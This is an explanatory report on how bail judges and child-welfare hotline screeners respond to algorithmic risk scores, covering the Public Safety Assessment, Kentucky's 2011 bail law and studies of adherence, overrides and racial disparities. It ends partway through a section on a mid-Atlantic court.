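# How Judges and Child-Welfare Call Screeners Respond to Algorithmic Risk Scores

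## The decisions, the scores and how responses to them are measured

A risk score is a number computed from records that ranks a person or family by the estimated chance of a defined bad outcome. American officials have used such scores for about a century. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess helped the Illinois parole board build a 21-factor instrument for predicting who would succeed on parole. Many judges now see a score when they set bail, and some see one when they sentence. Workers at some child-abuse hotlines see one when they decide which calls to pursue. The official almost always makes the final decision, so a score's effect on people depends on how officials respond to it.

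### The two decisions

Soon after an arrest, a judge or magistrate decides how the defendant, who is still legally innocent, will wait for trial. The judge can release the person on a promise to return, add supervision such as electronic monitoring or drug tests, set money bail, or order detention. *The Intuitive-Override Model* (DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, 2021), a study based on interviews with judges in three cities, notes that a judge may make dozens of these decisions in one court session, quickly and with limited information. A released defendant may miss a court date or be arrested again, both of which researchers call pretrial misconduct. A detained defendant may sit in jail even though he would have returned to court without being arrested again.

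A hotline decision starts with a referral, a report of suspected abuse or neglect that may name several children. A call screener uses the caller's account and the agency's records to decide whether to screen the referral in for an investigation or a milder assessment, or screen it out and close it. Agencies screen out referrals that contain no allegation of maltreatment, give too little information to act on, or belong with another agency. According to *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), an analysis by the blog Child Welfare Monitor of the federal report of the same name, agencies received an estimated 4.365 million referrals in fiscal 2024 and screened in 47.1 percent, down from 57.6 percent in 2017. The threshold for an investigation therefore changes with state policy, whether or not an agency introduces a score.

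Those national totals leave out most of Pennsylvania's calls. The state sends less serious neglect concerns to a separate track, "general protective services", which received 176,496 reports in 2024, compared with 41,070 on the track that federal statistics cover. Screeners in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) for general protective services referrals since 2016, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*.

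### How past records become a score

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (now Arnold Ventures), a philanthropy, developed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used pretrial tool. The developers collected about 1.5 million past cases from some 300 jurisdictions. According to the North Carolina Judicial Branch's *Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* (2016), roughly 750,000 were usable because the court had released the defendant and the files showed both the risk factors and what happened after release.

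The developers then measured how strongly each candidate factor was associated with each bad outcome. According to DeMichele and colleagues, the developers averaged the results across datasets and kept only factors whose effect was at least one standard deviation above the mean. For violent arrests they applied a stricter standard, keeping only factors that doubled the probability. Nine factors remained, eight about charges and criminal history and one about age. The formula uses no information on race, ethnicity or geography, as the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) points out, and none on jobs or housing.

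Each factor carries points in proportion to the strength of its link with the outcome. Pretrial staff look up the defendant's record, add the points and convert the totals into three results, which APPR's *How the PSA Works*, from the project that supports the tool's users, sets out as follows:

| Outcome | Factors that count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to appear in court | Pending charge at arrest; any prior conviction; missed court date in the past two years; older missed court date | Scale of 1 to 6 |
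| New arrest | Age; pending charge; prior misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions; missed court date in the past two years; prior sentence to incarceration | Scale of 1 to 6 |
| New violent arrest | Current violent offense; the same at age 20 or younger; pending charge; any prior conviction; prior violent conviction | Flag, present or absent |

PSA scores sort defendants into groups with clearly different failure rates, but even in the riskiest group, a judge who predicted failure would be wrong about half the time. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) checked the PSA against 10,872 felony cases from two New Mexico judicial districts. Ninety percent of defendants with the lowest failure-to-appear score came to court, compared with 48.5 percent of those with the highest. About 60 percent of defendants in the top category for new arrests had no new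 criminal activity. The tool predicted violence less accurately.

### Prediction, recommendation and default

A recommendation is an action that policy attaches to a risk score. A failure-to-appear score of 4 doesn't itself specify what a judge should do, and each locality writes its own recommendations. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* is a grid with one PSA scale along each side. A defendant who scores 1 on both is in risk level 1, a defendant with a 6 for failure to appear is in level 5, and a violence flag raises the level by one. Release conditions follow from the level. Another county could use the same scores with a stricter grid.

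The guidelines for these grids have changed. The older "decision-making framework" could recommend detention, while the newer "release conditions matrix" cannot. The same defendant with the same scores might therefore have received a recommendation of jail under the older version and supervised release under the newer one.

A default is stronger than a recommendation because it takes effect unless the official departs from it, sometimes with a written reason or a supervisor's approval. Most courts have not adopted defaults. Garrett and Monahan (2020) observe in *Judging Risk* that the states have made risk instruments advisory, neither presumptive nor mandatory. Kentucky's 2011 bail law is a partial exception. An override is any decision that departs from the recommendation, whether or not the recommendation was also a default.

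### How widely officials use scores in 2025 and 2026

Pretrial scores are common in the courts, though counts of their use are patchy. In 2015 the Pretrial Justice Institute estimated that about 10 percent of pretrial agencies used one. An undated campaign database, *Where Are PRAI Being Used*, later listed 11 entire states and 178 counties elsewhere that used one of the common national tools. *Jurisdictional Resource Factors Influencing Adoption and Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* (Grodensky, Comfort and colleagues, 2025) describes adoption as still increasing. New Mexico began using the Public Safety Assessment in a single county in 2017 and had it in 12 of its 13 judicial districts by December 2025.

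Child-protection agencies have moved more slowly. Most still rely on risk forms that workers fill in by hand, according to *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), a brief from the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF), which wants them to switch to automated models. Representatives of 21 state and local agencies attended an ACF meeting on the subject in December 2025. StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* reported that only four of the states represented (California, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania) had counties using predictive models. A wider survey, the ACLU's *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021), found predictive tools in use in parts of at least 11 states, but it also counted tools that rate locations.

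Federal money may change this. In 2026 ACF awarded about $600,000 each to ten jurisdictions for three-year pilots due to begin on September 30. StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* lists eight states, including Texas, Ohio and New Jersey, plus the District of Columbia and the Muscogee Creek Nation. Some recipients will use models to sort hotline calls. ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) requires recipients to explain how they will set risk thresholds and how far they will allow overrides.

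### Adherence and influence

Adherence, the share of decisions that match the recommendation, is the easiest response to measure, and it varies widely. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, found that 15 percent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time. In Harris County, Texas, a federal court found that judges departed from release recommendations in as many as 66 percent of cases.

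These figures measure how often decisions match the recommendation, which can differ from how much the scores change decisions. Suppose a judge sees the score in 100 cases and matches the recommendation in 70, but would have matched it in 65 of those cases without the score. Adherence is 70 percent, and the score has raised agreement by 5 points. A second judge matches the recommendation in 50 of 100 cases but would have matched it in only 20 without the score. The second judge's adherence is lower, but the score has raised agreement by 30 points.

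The 5 points are a net figure. The score may have moved nine of the first judge's decisions toward the recommendation and four away from it, perhaps because the judge distrusted the tool in certain kinds of cases. It would then have changed thirteen decisions. Let *D*(1) be the decision in a case when the judge sees the score, *D*(0) the decision when the judge does not, and *R* the recommendation. Adherence is the share of cases in which *D*(1) = *R*. Influence concerns the difference between *D*(1) and *D*(0), and nobody observes both for the same case.

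Adherence may be high even when a score has little influence on decisions. The judges who spoke most warmly of the PSA to DeMichele and colleagues thought it useful for younger and less experienced judges, but they tended to see it as confirming decisions they had already reached themselves.

### Designs that measure influence

Since *D*(0) is missing for every case in which the official saw a score, researchers have to estimate it from other cases.

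The simplest way to measure the response is to compare decisions before and after a court adopts the tool. This works only if nothing else changed, and courts usually adopt scores as part of a larger reform. APPR's *PSA Research*, a digest of evaluations, reports that judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, relied less on money bail after the PSA arrived. But the largest change came at the first hearing before a magistrate, which took place before staff had completed the PSA. The evaluators suggested that the PSA had set off a change in local culture. That may be right, but the scores themselves cannot have caused the change at that hearing. The result also depends on how long the evaluation runs. In Lucas County, Ohio, the release rate was 70 percent just after the PSA's introduction and averaged above 80 percent in the study's final months. Comparing the court with similar places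 that did not adopt a tool helps, provided decisions in both would otherwise have changed in the same way.

A comparison at a cutoff, or regression discontinuity, compares cases just above and just below the score at which a recommendation changes. For example, if a hotline flags every referral with a predicted risk of 20 percent or more, families at 19.8 and 20.1 percent are practically alike, but only the second group gets the flag, so the flag explains any jump in investigations at the cutoff. The method fails if staff can move a case across the cutoff by changing how they enter its details. It also needs a fine-grained score, which a six-point scale does not supply unless researchers can obtain the underlying points. The result applies to cases near the cutoff and provides little evidence about how officials treat the highest scores. It also measures the effect of the flag rather than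 the effect of seeing a score, since officials may have seen scores for cases on both sides of the cutoff.

The most direct design is to randomize, case by case, whether the official gets the score, so that the two groups of cases otherwise differ only by chance. A bail court in Dane County, Wisconsin, and a child-welfare agency in Larimer County, Colorado, have both run such trials. These trials first estimate the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of making the score available whether or not anyone looks at it. If screeners open the score in half of the cases where it is available, and it raises investigations by 10 percentage points in those they open, the intention-to-treat effect is 5 points. Seeing scores in some cases may also change how an official judges cases without them. This spillover would make the two groups look more alike than they should.

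### Selective labels

A score can change decisions without improving them. To tell whether it improved them, researchers need to know what happened to the people involved, but they have that information for only some of them. For example, only defendants whom a judge released can commit misconduct before trial. This is called the selective labels problem, and it affects both the tools and the studies of their users. The PSA's developers worked from data on released defendants, and Severson and colleagues had to drop everyone who stayed in custody throughout the case.

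The group whose outcomes under release are unknown can be large. In Fulton County, Georgia, 13,965 people spent their whole pretrial period in jail during a study covering 2017 and 2018, and nearly 40 percent of those detained had one of the two lowest failure-to-appear scores. The judges may have known something about them that the formula left out. Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 people, and the judge detains 20 of them. Of the 80 released, eight miss court or are arrested. If the 20 detained would have failed at the same rate, jailing them prevented two failures. At six times that rate, it prevented 12. The court's records would be the same in both cases because they only show how the 80 released people behaved after release.

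This also limits what anyone can conclude about the psychology of overrides. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it predicts better than one's own judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without the usual checking, even when the output is wrong. A low or high rate of adherence isn't enough to identify either one, because a researcher also has to know when the score was the better guide.

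Comparing judges partly solves the problem. If cases reach judges more or less by chance, a lenient judge releases some people whom a strict colleague would have detained, so some of the missing outcomes can be observed. Anwar and colleagues found that judges who often followed the tool released more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did, with no difference in recidivism across all the defendants assigned to each group. This is fairly strong evidence that the strict judges' extra detentions did little to improve safety, provided the two groups of judges faced similar defendants.

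Hotline data are incomplete in a different way. A family whose referral the agency screened out may come back in a later call, so the agency can learn some of what happened, but harm that nobody reports stays out of the data. The outcome a score predicts is also often the agency's own decision, such as removing a child from home. Jason Baron, an economist at Duke University who studies these models, told StateScoop that a high score in the system he tested means a child is very likely to be removed within two years. If a high score leads officials to look harder at a family, it can make that removal more likely.

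## Kentucky's 2011 bail law

House Bill 463 took effect in Kentucky on June 8, 2011. It required judges to consider a defendant's risk level when setting bail, and it recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Judges had to give a reason if they required money bail from these defendants, which made release without it a weak default. Two researchers have used the state's court records to study how judges responded. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, examined the law's overall effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, first studied how judges' responses differed by race, then tried to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score.

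### What the law changed

Kentucky's judges were familiar with risk scores before the 2011 law. In 1976, the year it banned commercial bail bonds, the state began using them with a six-question form from the Vera Institute. In 2006, Kentucky Pretrial Services, a state agency that serves the courts in all 120 counties, switched to the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, which it had built from its own records.

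*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how the agency's officers delivered the score by telephone. An officer interviewed the defendant after booking, calculated the score and called a judge within 24 hours. The officer told the judge about the defendant and the alleged incident, and the judge decided in a few minutes. The defendant was not on the call, and no prosecutor had reviewed the charges.

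The agency revised the formula on March 18, 2011, less than three months before the law took effect. Officers then added points for 12 items:

| Points | Items |
|---|---|
| 7 | New charge while another case is pending |
| 3 | Prior conviction for felony escape |
| 2 each | No verified local address for the past year; missed court date in a felony or misdemeanor case; prior misdemeanor conviction; history of drug or alcohol abuse |
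| 1 each | No verified means of support; current charge is a class A, B or C felony; missed court date in a criminal traffic case; prior felony conviction; prior violent conviction; on probation or parole for a felony |

A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Officers told judges the level but not the points. A defendant with a pending case, a missed court date, a misdemeanor conviction and no verified address had 13 points, so the officer reported moderate risk. A defendant who also had an old felony conviction had 14, so the officer reported high risk. Under House Bill 463, the first defendant got a recommendation of release without money bail, and the second got no recommendation.

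The law did not change this calculation. It made discussion of the risk level mandatory rather than optional, and it attached the recommendation to the low and moderate levels. Judges could easily depart from the recommendation, because saying "flight risk" to the officer on the phone was a sufficient reason.

Responding to a decade of growth in the number of people behind bars, legislators recommended bail without money for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, meaning those below 14. About 90 percent of cases fell in that range, but before the law judges had set bail without money in only 32 percent of all cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. The cutoff of 14 was therefore a policy decision to recommend against money bail in most of the cases where judges had been using it.

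### Less money bail, but few additional releases

Stevenson used an interrupted time series to analyze more than a million criminal cases, with data running into 2016. In this method, researchers use the trend before a law to estimate what would have happened without it, and they attribute a break in the trend at the law's start to the law.

Within months, judges changed the kind of bail they set. According to The Intercept (2020), Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points. The effect was larger for low- and moderate-risk defendants, as expected, since the recommendation covered only them.

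The number of people released from jail changed much less. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report in a policy brief that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released rose from 63 to 67 percent. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen to 100 percent.

Money bail doesn't always keep people in jail, which probably explains much of the difference between the 13 points and the 4. If a judge waives $500 bail for a defendant who would have paid it the same afternoon, the bail statistics change but the jail population does not. Before the law, judges waived money bail for only about 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants, yet 63 percent of the group got out, so many must have been paying. Judges may also have set higher bail for the people who still had to pay, which would have offset some of the new releases.

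The law allowed overrides, so full adherence is a demanding standard, but forecasters have often assumed it when estimating what risk scores could achieve. Albright cites an estimate by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that handing bail decisions to an algorithm could cut jail populations by 42 percent with no increase in crime. Kentucky's judges still made the decisions, so such an estimate is of little use for predicting what would happen there.

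The first official figures from Kentucky Pretrial Services showed that pretrial misconduct fell from the year before the law to the year after, as monitored conditional releases rose, according to *Kentucky Pretrial Services Legislative Impact Report* (2012), a blog post about the agency's findings. Stevenson used a longer series and found that missed court dates and arrests before trial both increased.

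Stevenson's result deserves more weight. One provision of House Bill 463, which ran to about 150 pages, required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. The defendants who came before judges in the law's first year therefore differed as a group from those of the year before.

Some increase in misconduct is to be expected when courts release more people. In addition, people who would otherwise have paid bail and gone home no longer had that financial reason to return to court, and they probably outnumbered the additional people released. The increase therefore does not prove that judges released unusually risky defendants, but it is evidence against the hope that scores would let Kentucky release more people without more misconduct.

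### The return to money bail

By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial increase in release without money bail had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways." Ashley Spalding, research director at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, said in the same article that judges were overriding the tool and often disregarding it.

In July 2013 Kentucky replaced its own tool with the nationally developed Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and was the first jurisdiction to use it. The PSA dropped the old tool's questions about address, means of support and drug use. By 2016, after two and a half years of use, the PSA had not restored the early gains. The 2016 figures do not show whether money bail would have returned faster under the old tool.

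Stevenson attributes judges' return to old practice to habit, and the law made that return easy. Judges could override a recommendation in a few words, without a supervisor's approval. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* adds that nobody oversaw how judges used or rejected the scores, and that later legal changes gave judges more room to ignore recommendations. If those changes mattered, judges were using their new discretion as well as returning to old practice.

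Experience may have pushed judges in the same direction, since they see releases go wrong but never learn which detentions were unnecessary. This is conjecture for Kentucky, because the court records don't show judges' reasons. The fading is also harder to explain than the initial jump, whose sharpness and timing in June 2011 suggest that the law caused it. A gradual decline over several years could partly reflect changes in crime, policing or local politics.

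### Separating the recommendation from the score

Stevenson's estimates cover all of House Bill 463's effects on bail. Albright tried to estimate how much of the change came from the recommendation alone, using about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 18, 2011 to June 30, 2013, when the formula stayed the same. Albright dropped offenses for which the law replaced arrest with a citation, so that the change in policing would not distort the results. The court files contained only risk levels, so Albright recalculated each defendant's points from the 12 items.

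The simplest comparison uses high-risk defendants as a control group, since the law gave judges no recommendation for them. Release without money rose by 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk ones, an increase of about half from a base of 31 percent. This implies that judges' decisions matched the recommendation only around 46 percent of the time after the law, and that judges would have made two-thirds of those matching decisions anyway.

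Release without money increased at every risk score from 0 to 13. For defendants with a score of 0, it rose 14.8 percentage points from 60 percent. For those with a score of 13, it rose 10.1 percentage points from 18 percent.

Albright also compared defendants on either side of the cutoff between scores of 13 and 14. After the law, judges released those just below it without money bail 12.7 percentage points more often than those just above it. The recommendation doesn't explain the whole gap, because the officer also says "high" instead of "moderate" above the cutoff, and defendants just above it are more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before June 2011, when there was no recommendation and the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Judges released 16 percent of defendants with a score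 of 14 without money bail, so this is an increase of about 40 percent over that rate.

Discussing the risk level was optional before the law, so some judges may have heard it for the first time afterward, and the 6.2 points would then include some effect of the score itself. At the cutoff between low and moderate risk, the label changes but the recommendation does not, so a comparison there measures the effect of the label alone. The effect of the "low" label was 9.9 points after the law and about 2 points smaller before it. If judges respond to a label in the same way whenever they hear it, they must have already been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases before the law.

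This figure sets limits on the recommendation's effect. Let *L* be the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high," *F* the effect of the difference in felony convictions, and *R* the effect of the recommendation, all in percentage points at the upper cutoff:

- Before the law: 0.8*L* + *F* = 6.5
- After the law: *R* + *L* + *F* = 12.7

If the label had no effect, *F* is 6.5 and *R* is 6.2. If the label accounted for the whole earlier jump, *L* is about 8.1 and *R* is about 4.6. Dividing *R* by the base of 16 percent gives the increase Albright reports, roughly 30 to 40 percent. An earlier version of the paper put the effect at 50 percent, and *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), a plain-language account from the Minneapolis Fed, repeats that figure.

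Albright also ran a check that does not depend on this arithmetic. Among people facing misdemeanor charges who had none of the tool's risk factors, release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points. Requiring judges to discuss the risk level should have made little difference for this group, because a judge hardly needs a score to see that such defendants are low risk.

The main weakness is that Albright could use less than three months of decisions from before the law, because the formula changed in March 2011. High scores are also rare, with only 22 cases scoring 18 in those months. The estimate of the jump is therefore much noisier before the law than after it, and the 80 percent figure depends on a 2-point difference that is not statistically significant. Given the large increase among obviously low-risk defendants, the recommendation probably had some effect, but the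 range of 30 to 40 percent is less certain than it looks.

### Why a recommendation might change a decision

Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would face if a release went wrong. A judge looks careless if someone released without money bail commits a crime, but rarely looks mistaken for requiring money bail that keeps someone in jail.

Albright puts this into a simple model. Let *p* be the chance of misconduct if the judge asks for no money, and *M* the damage to the judge's reputation if that happens. Let *q* be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and *J* the cost to the judge of jailing someone. The model assumes that the judge suffers no blame for misconduct after demanding money, since the judge appears to have taken a precaution. The judge then demands money when

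*p* × *M* > *q* × *J*.

If *q* is 0.4, *J* is 1 and *M* is 4 (invented values), the judge demands money from anyone whose chance of misconduct is above 10 percent. A recommendation to release changes neither the defendant's risk nor the judge's view of it, but it lets the judge point to the legislature if something goes wrong. If that lowers *M* from 4 to 2.5, the threshold rises to 16 percent, and defendants with a risk between 10 and 16 percent now go home without paying.

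Under this model, a recommendation reduces the consequences of a mistake for judges, so release without money bail should have increased at low and moderate risk and stayed the same at high risk, which is what Albright found. If the recommendation had only told judges how risky a defendant was, it should have changed little in Kentucky, because most judges already knew the risk level.

Other explanations predict the same pattern. Judges may have felt a duty to follow the legislature's stated preference, or they may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason. Either motive would increase release without money bail only where the recommendation applied. Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal and comes from outside Kentucky. Judges in New York City said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man out on low bail killed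 several people, and a prosecutor faced calls for removal partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. These cases make the blame explanation plausible but do not establish it for Kentucky, and Albright says only that the results are consistent with a change in the drawbacks of certain decisions for judges.

The simplest version of the theory doesn't easily explain the fading. If the legislature protected judges from blame in 2011, it is not obvious why that protection should have been weaker in 2016. Judges may have learned that voters blamed them anyway, but this can't be tested with either Stevenson's data or Albright's.

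There is stronger evidence that recommendations affect decisions, whatever the reason. Albright cites work on sentencing guidelines by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Piehl, which found that recommendations affected the sentences judges imposed even when calculation errors had made them too high or too low. David Hausman found that US immigration authorities' release rate fell by half after their risk tool stopped recommending release, though the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

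### Racial differences within and between courtrooms

Albright's 2019 paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that the law widened the gap between Black and white defendants in initial bail decisions for two reasons. Judges in counties with larger white populations followed the new default more often than judges in counties with larger Black populations. The same judge was also more likely to override the recommendation for a moderate-risk Black defendant than for a similar white defendant. Criminal Legal News reports the second finding but credits the study to Stevenson.

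The difference between counties can produce a racial gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. If a judge in a mostly white county begins waiving money bail for 20 more defendants in every hundred, of any race, while a judge in a county with many Black defendants does so for only five more, white defendants across the state gain more from the law. This is possible in Kentucky because fewer than 5 percent of defendants are Black in over half of its counties, while more than 30 percent are Black in a handful.

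Albright (2024), an earlier version of the paper on recommendations, examined the same question using data from 2011 to 2013. The recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races were released without money bail at similar rates. Afterward, white defendants in this group were about 10 points more likely than Black defendants to be released this way, even though the recommendation was the same for everyone in the group.

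Differences in risk scores explain only part of the statewide gap. Black defendants had higher scores on average (6.4, compared with 5.3 for white defendants), mostly because more of them had missed court dates or had felony or violent convictions. If judges had always followed the recommendations, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to be released without money bail. The actual gap was 9.3 percentage points, so judges' overrides made it nearly three times as large.

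Most of the racial difference in the recommendation's effect came from differences between judges. It shrank from 8.0 points to 1.7 and was no longer statistically significant when Albright allowed each judge to have a separate overall response to the law. Stevenson found a similar pattern in actual releases from jail. Judges who saw more white defendants became more lenient after the law, and the change in racial disparity disappeared once Stevenson allowed for different trends across circuit courts.

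This makes unequal treatment by the same judge the less certain of the two sources, but does not rule it out. The 1.7-point estimate has a margin of error of about 7 points in either direction. The 2024 analysis also pools low- and moderate-risk defendants, while the 2019 finding concerns only moderate-risk defendants. A "moderate" label leaves more room for interpretation than a "low" one, and judges could have interpreted it differently depending on the defendant's race without changing the pooled figure much.

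The reason some judges responded less than others is also unclear. On average, judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher responded 4.1 points less to the recommendation. The judge's race, sex, experience and electoral competition did not explain this, nor did earlier rates of missed court dates and rearrest. But the relationship was no longer statistically significant when Albright also controlled for the county's population and whether it was rural. Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed places may expect less political protection from a recommendation. Urban and rural judges could just as well differ for reasons unrelated to race, and 94 judges are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

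### Mandatory scores or a new recommendation

Stevenson treats House Bill 463 as the law that made risk assessment a compulsory part of bail decisions, while Albright treats it as adding a recommendation to scores judges already had. The difference matters to other courts because they can adopt a score without a recommendation.

The evidence supports Albright on the kind of bail that judges set. Kentucky had been scoring defendants for 35 years, the formula did not change in June 2011, and judges were probably using the risk level in about four cases out of five. Requiring discussion of the level can therefore explain only a small part of the change at the cutoff, and even less of the increase among defendants who were obviously low risk.

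Nobody has made the same separation for release from jail, missed court dates or rearrests. Stevenson's estimates for these outcomes measure the effect of the whole law. That is the right measure for a legislator considering a similar bill, but it does not show how judges would respond to scores they had never seen before. Stevenson's work is also the main evidence for the fading, since Albright's data end in June 2013.

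### Kentucky since 2013

Officers still tell judges about risk by telephone. Albright listened to eight recorded calls available in 2019, in which officers gave the risk score, the charges and the police description of the incident. For some cases, however, the state stopped relying on judges to follow a recommendation. Under Administrative Release, which was phased in between 2013 and 2017, Kentucky releases eligible defendants without a judge's decision (Albright 2025).

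Albright (2022), an earlier version of that study, estimates that the program reduced the number of people in jail awaiting trial by more than 25 on an average day. It had no detectable effect on rearrest, but it added about 364 missed court appearances a year. By Albright's calculation, the program is worthwhile if one missed appearance does less harm than 26 days in jail. The program made adherence automatic for these defendants by taking the judge out of the decision, but the reduction in detention was modest for a state with 120 counties.

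Money bail remains common for everyone else. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* found that judges required money in nearly 60 percent of cases, years after the reform. Practice still varies greatly by county. In Boyd County, only 17 percent of defendants were granted release without financial conditions in 2018, according to *Justice on a Budget*, an article in the Kentucky Law Journal.

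In August of that year, a judge in Fayette County set bail at $7,500 for Keith White, whom police had arrested on drug, gun and traffic charges. McKay recounts that White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before trial. Kentucky has since capped the bail that a charity may post for a defendant at $5,000, so a charity could not now pay an amount like White's.

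## Whether judges' overrides improve on the score

After 2011, Kentucky's judges still demanded money from about half of the defendants for whom the law recommended release without it. Such overrides can improve on the score when a judge spots a danger that the formula leaves out, but they make decisions worse when the judge reacts to something irrelevant. Economists have tried to find out which is more common. An early study simulated a court that released people strictly by predicted risk, and a later one followed judges who saw a score and often overrode it.

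### The forecast for New York City

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017; Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2018) uses 758,027 New York City cases from November 2008 to November 2013 in which a judge decided whether to release a defendant. Judges released 73.6 percent of the defendants, and 15.2 percent of those released missed a court date. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of nonappearance, so the researchers trained their model to predict only that. In their often-cited crime forecast, "crime" therefore means a missed court date.

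The model combined many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it. The researchers trained it on released defendants and tested it on cases they had kept out of the training data. Its predictions differed most from the judges' decisions for the defendants it rated riskiest. The model predicted that 62.6 percent of the riskiest 1 percent would miss court. Judges released almost half of this group, and 56.3 percent of those released did miss court.

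A judge may know that a defendant is risky and still think jail too harsh, so these releases don't prove that judges misjudged anyone's risk. To separate the two explanations, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with stricter ones who heard similar cases. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 percent of defendants, and the next fifth detained another 6.6 percent. If the stricter group had ranked defendants as the model did, all the extra detentions would have come from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants. Only a third did, and the rest came from throughout the risk range. The extra detentions reduced missed court dates by 9.9 percent, while detaining the same number of people in order of predicted risk would have reduced them by 20.1 percent.

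This comparison avoids the selective labels problem because it only adds detentions to the lenient judges' caseload, where the outcomes of released defendants are known. The problem still affects the headline forecast, which comes from simulating a court that ranked everyone by predicted risk and released the lowest-risk people first. With the same number of releases, that court would have had about 25 percent fewer missed court dates. Or it could have jailed about 42 percent fewer people, the figure that Albright cites, with no increase in missed court dates.

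The simulation releases some people whom judges had jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues estimated these people's outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. If the judges had jailed people for good reasons that don't appear in the records, this method would make them look safer than they were. The researchers repeated the calculation with fairly extreme assumptions about such hidden risks and still found gains.

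The forecast also assumes that judges want only to prevent missed court dates, that bail is a choice between release and jail, and, most importantly, that the court follows the model's ranking in every case. Kleinberg and colleagues warned that real judges might not comply fully and that the figures showed only the scope of the potential gains. The judges in their data already received a recommendation based on a six-item checklist that included whether the defendant had a phone, a local address and any earlier warrants.

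In another test relevant to overrides, the researchers trained a second model to predict the judges' own decisions from the case records. When a judge's decision differed from the model's prediction, something outside the records must have influenced the judge, such as the defendant's manner or the judge's mood. If these influences had improved decisions, the judges should have done better than the model that predicted them, but they did considerably worse.

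New York later adopted a new tool, though not the one in the simulation. ideas42 (2021), a behavioral design organization, describes how it worked with the city and other partners between 2017 and 2019 to redesign the release assessment. From 2021 to 2023 this assessment recommended release on recognizance, meaning on a promise to return, for 88 percent of defendants, according to the Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025). Judges granted it much less often, especially for felonies:

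| Charge | Tool recommended release on recognizance | Judges granted it |
|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanor | 92% | 78% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% |
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% |

How often judges followed the recommendation also varied by borough. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) reports that in nonviolent felony cases, judges' decisions matched the recommendation 72 percent of the time in the Bronx but only 39 to 43 percent in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island.

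The simulation assumed that judges would follow every recommendation, and these figures show how far New York's judges were from doing so. They don't test the simulation's forecast, because the tool was different and New York restricted the use of bail in January 2020. A departure from the recommendation also didn't always mean jail, since a judge could release someone under supervision.

### A court where judges saw the scores

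Whether a court would gain by always following the score depends on how good its judges' overrides are. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang measured this using 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. The 2023 working paper gives the details, and the version published in the Review of Economic Studies in 2025 has the same main finding.

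The city had built its own risk tool and had given judges scores since the mid-2000s. The version in the study rated defendants from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing court and from 1 to 6 on their risk of a new arrest. Together, the two scores determined the recommendation, which was release without conditions in about 25 percent of cases and release with check-ins by phone or in person in another 59 percent. The remaining 16 percent of defendants had the highest new-arrest score, and the tool always recommended detaining them, even if the charge was minor. It never recommended money bail.

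Judges received the scores in a written report that also contained information the formula did not use, including the defendant's race, address and telephone number and a detailed description of the charges. Pretrial officers could recommend departing from the tool with a supervisor's approval, and did so in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always in favor of detention. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which was held by video and took less than five minutes. The researchers obtained copies of the reports, so they knew most of what the judges knew.

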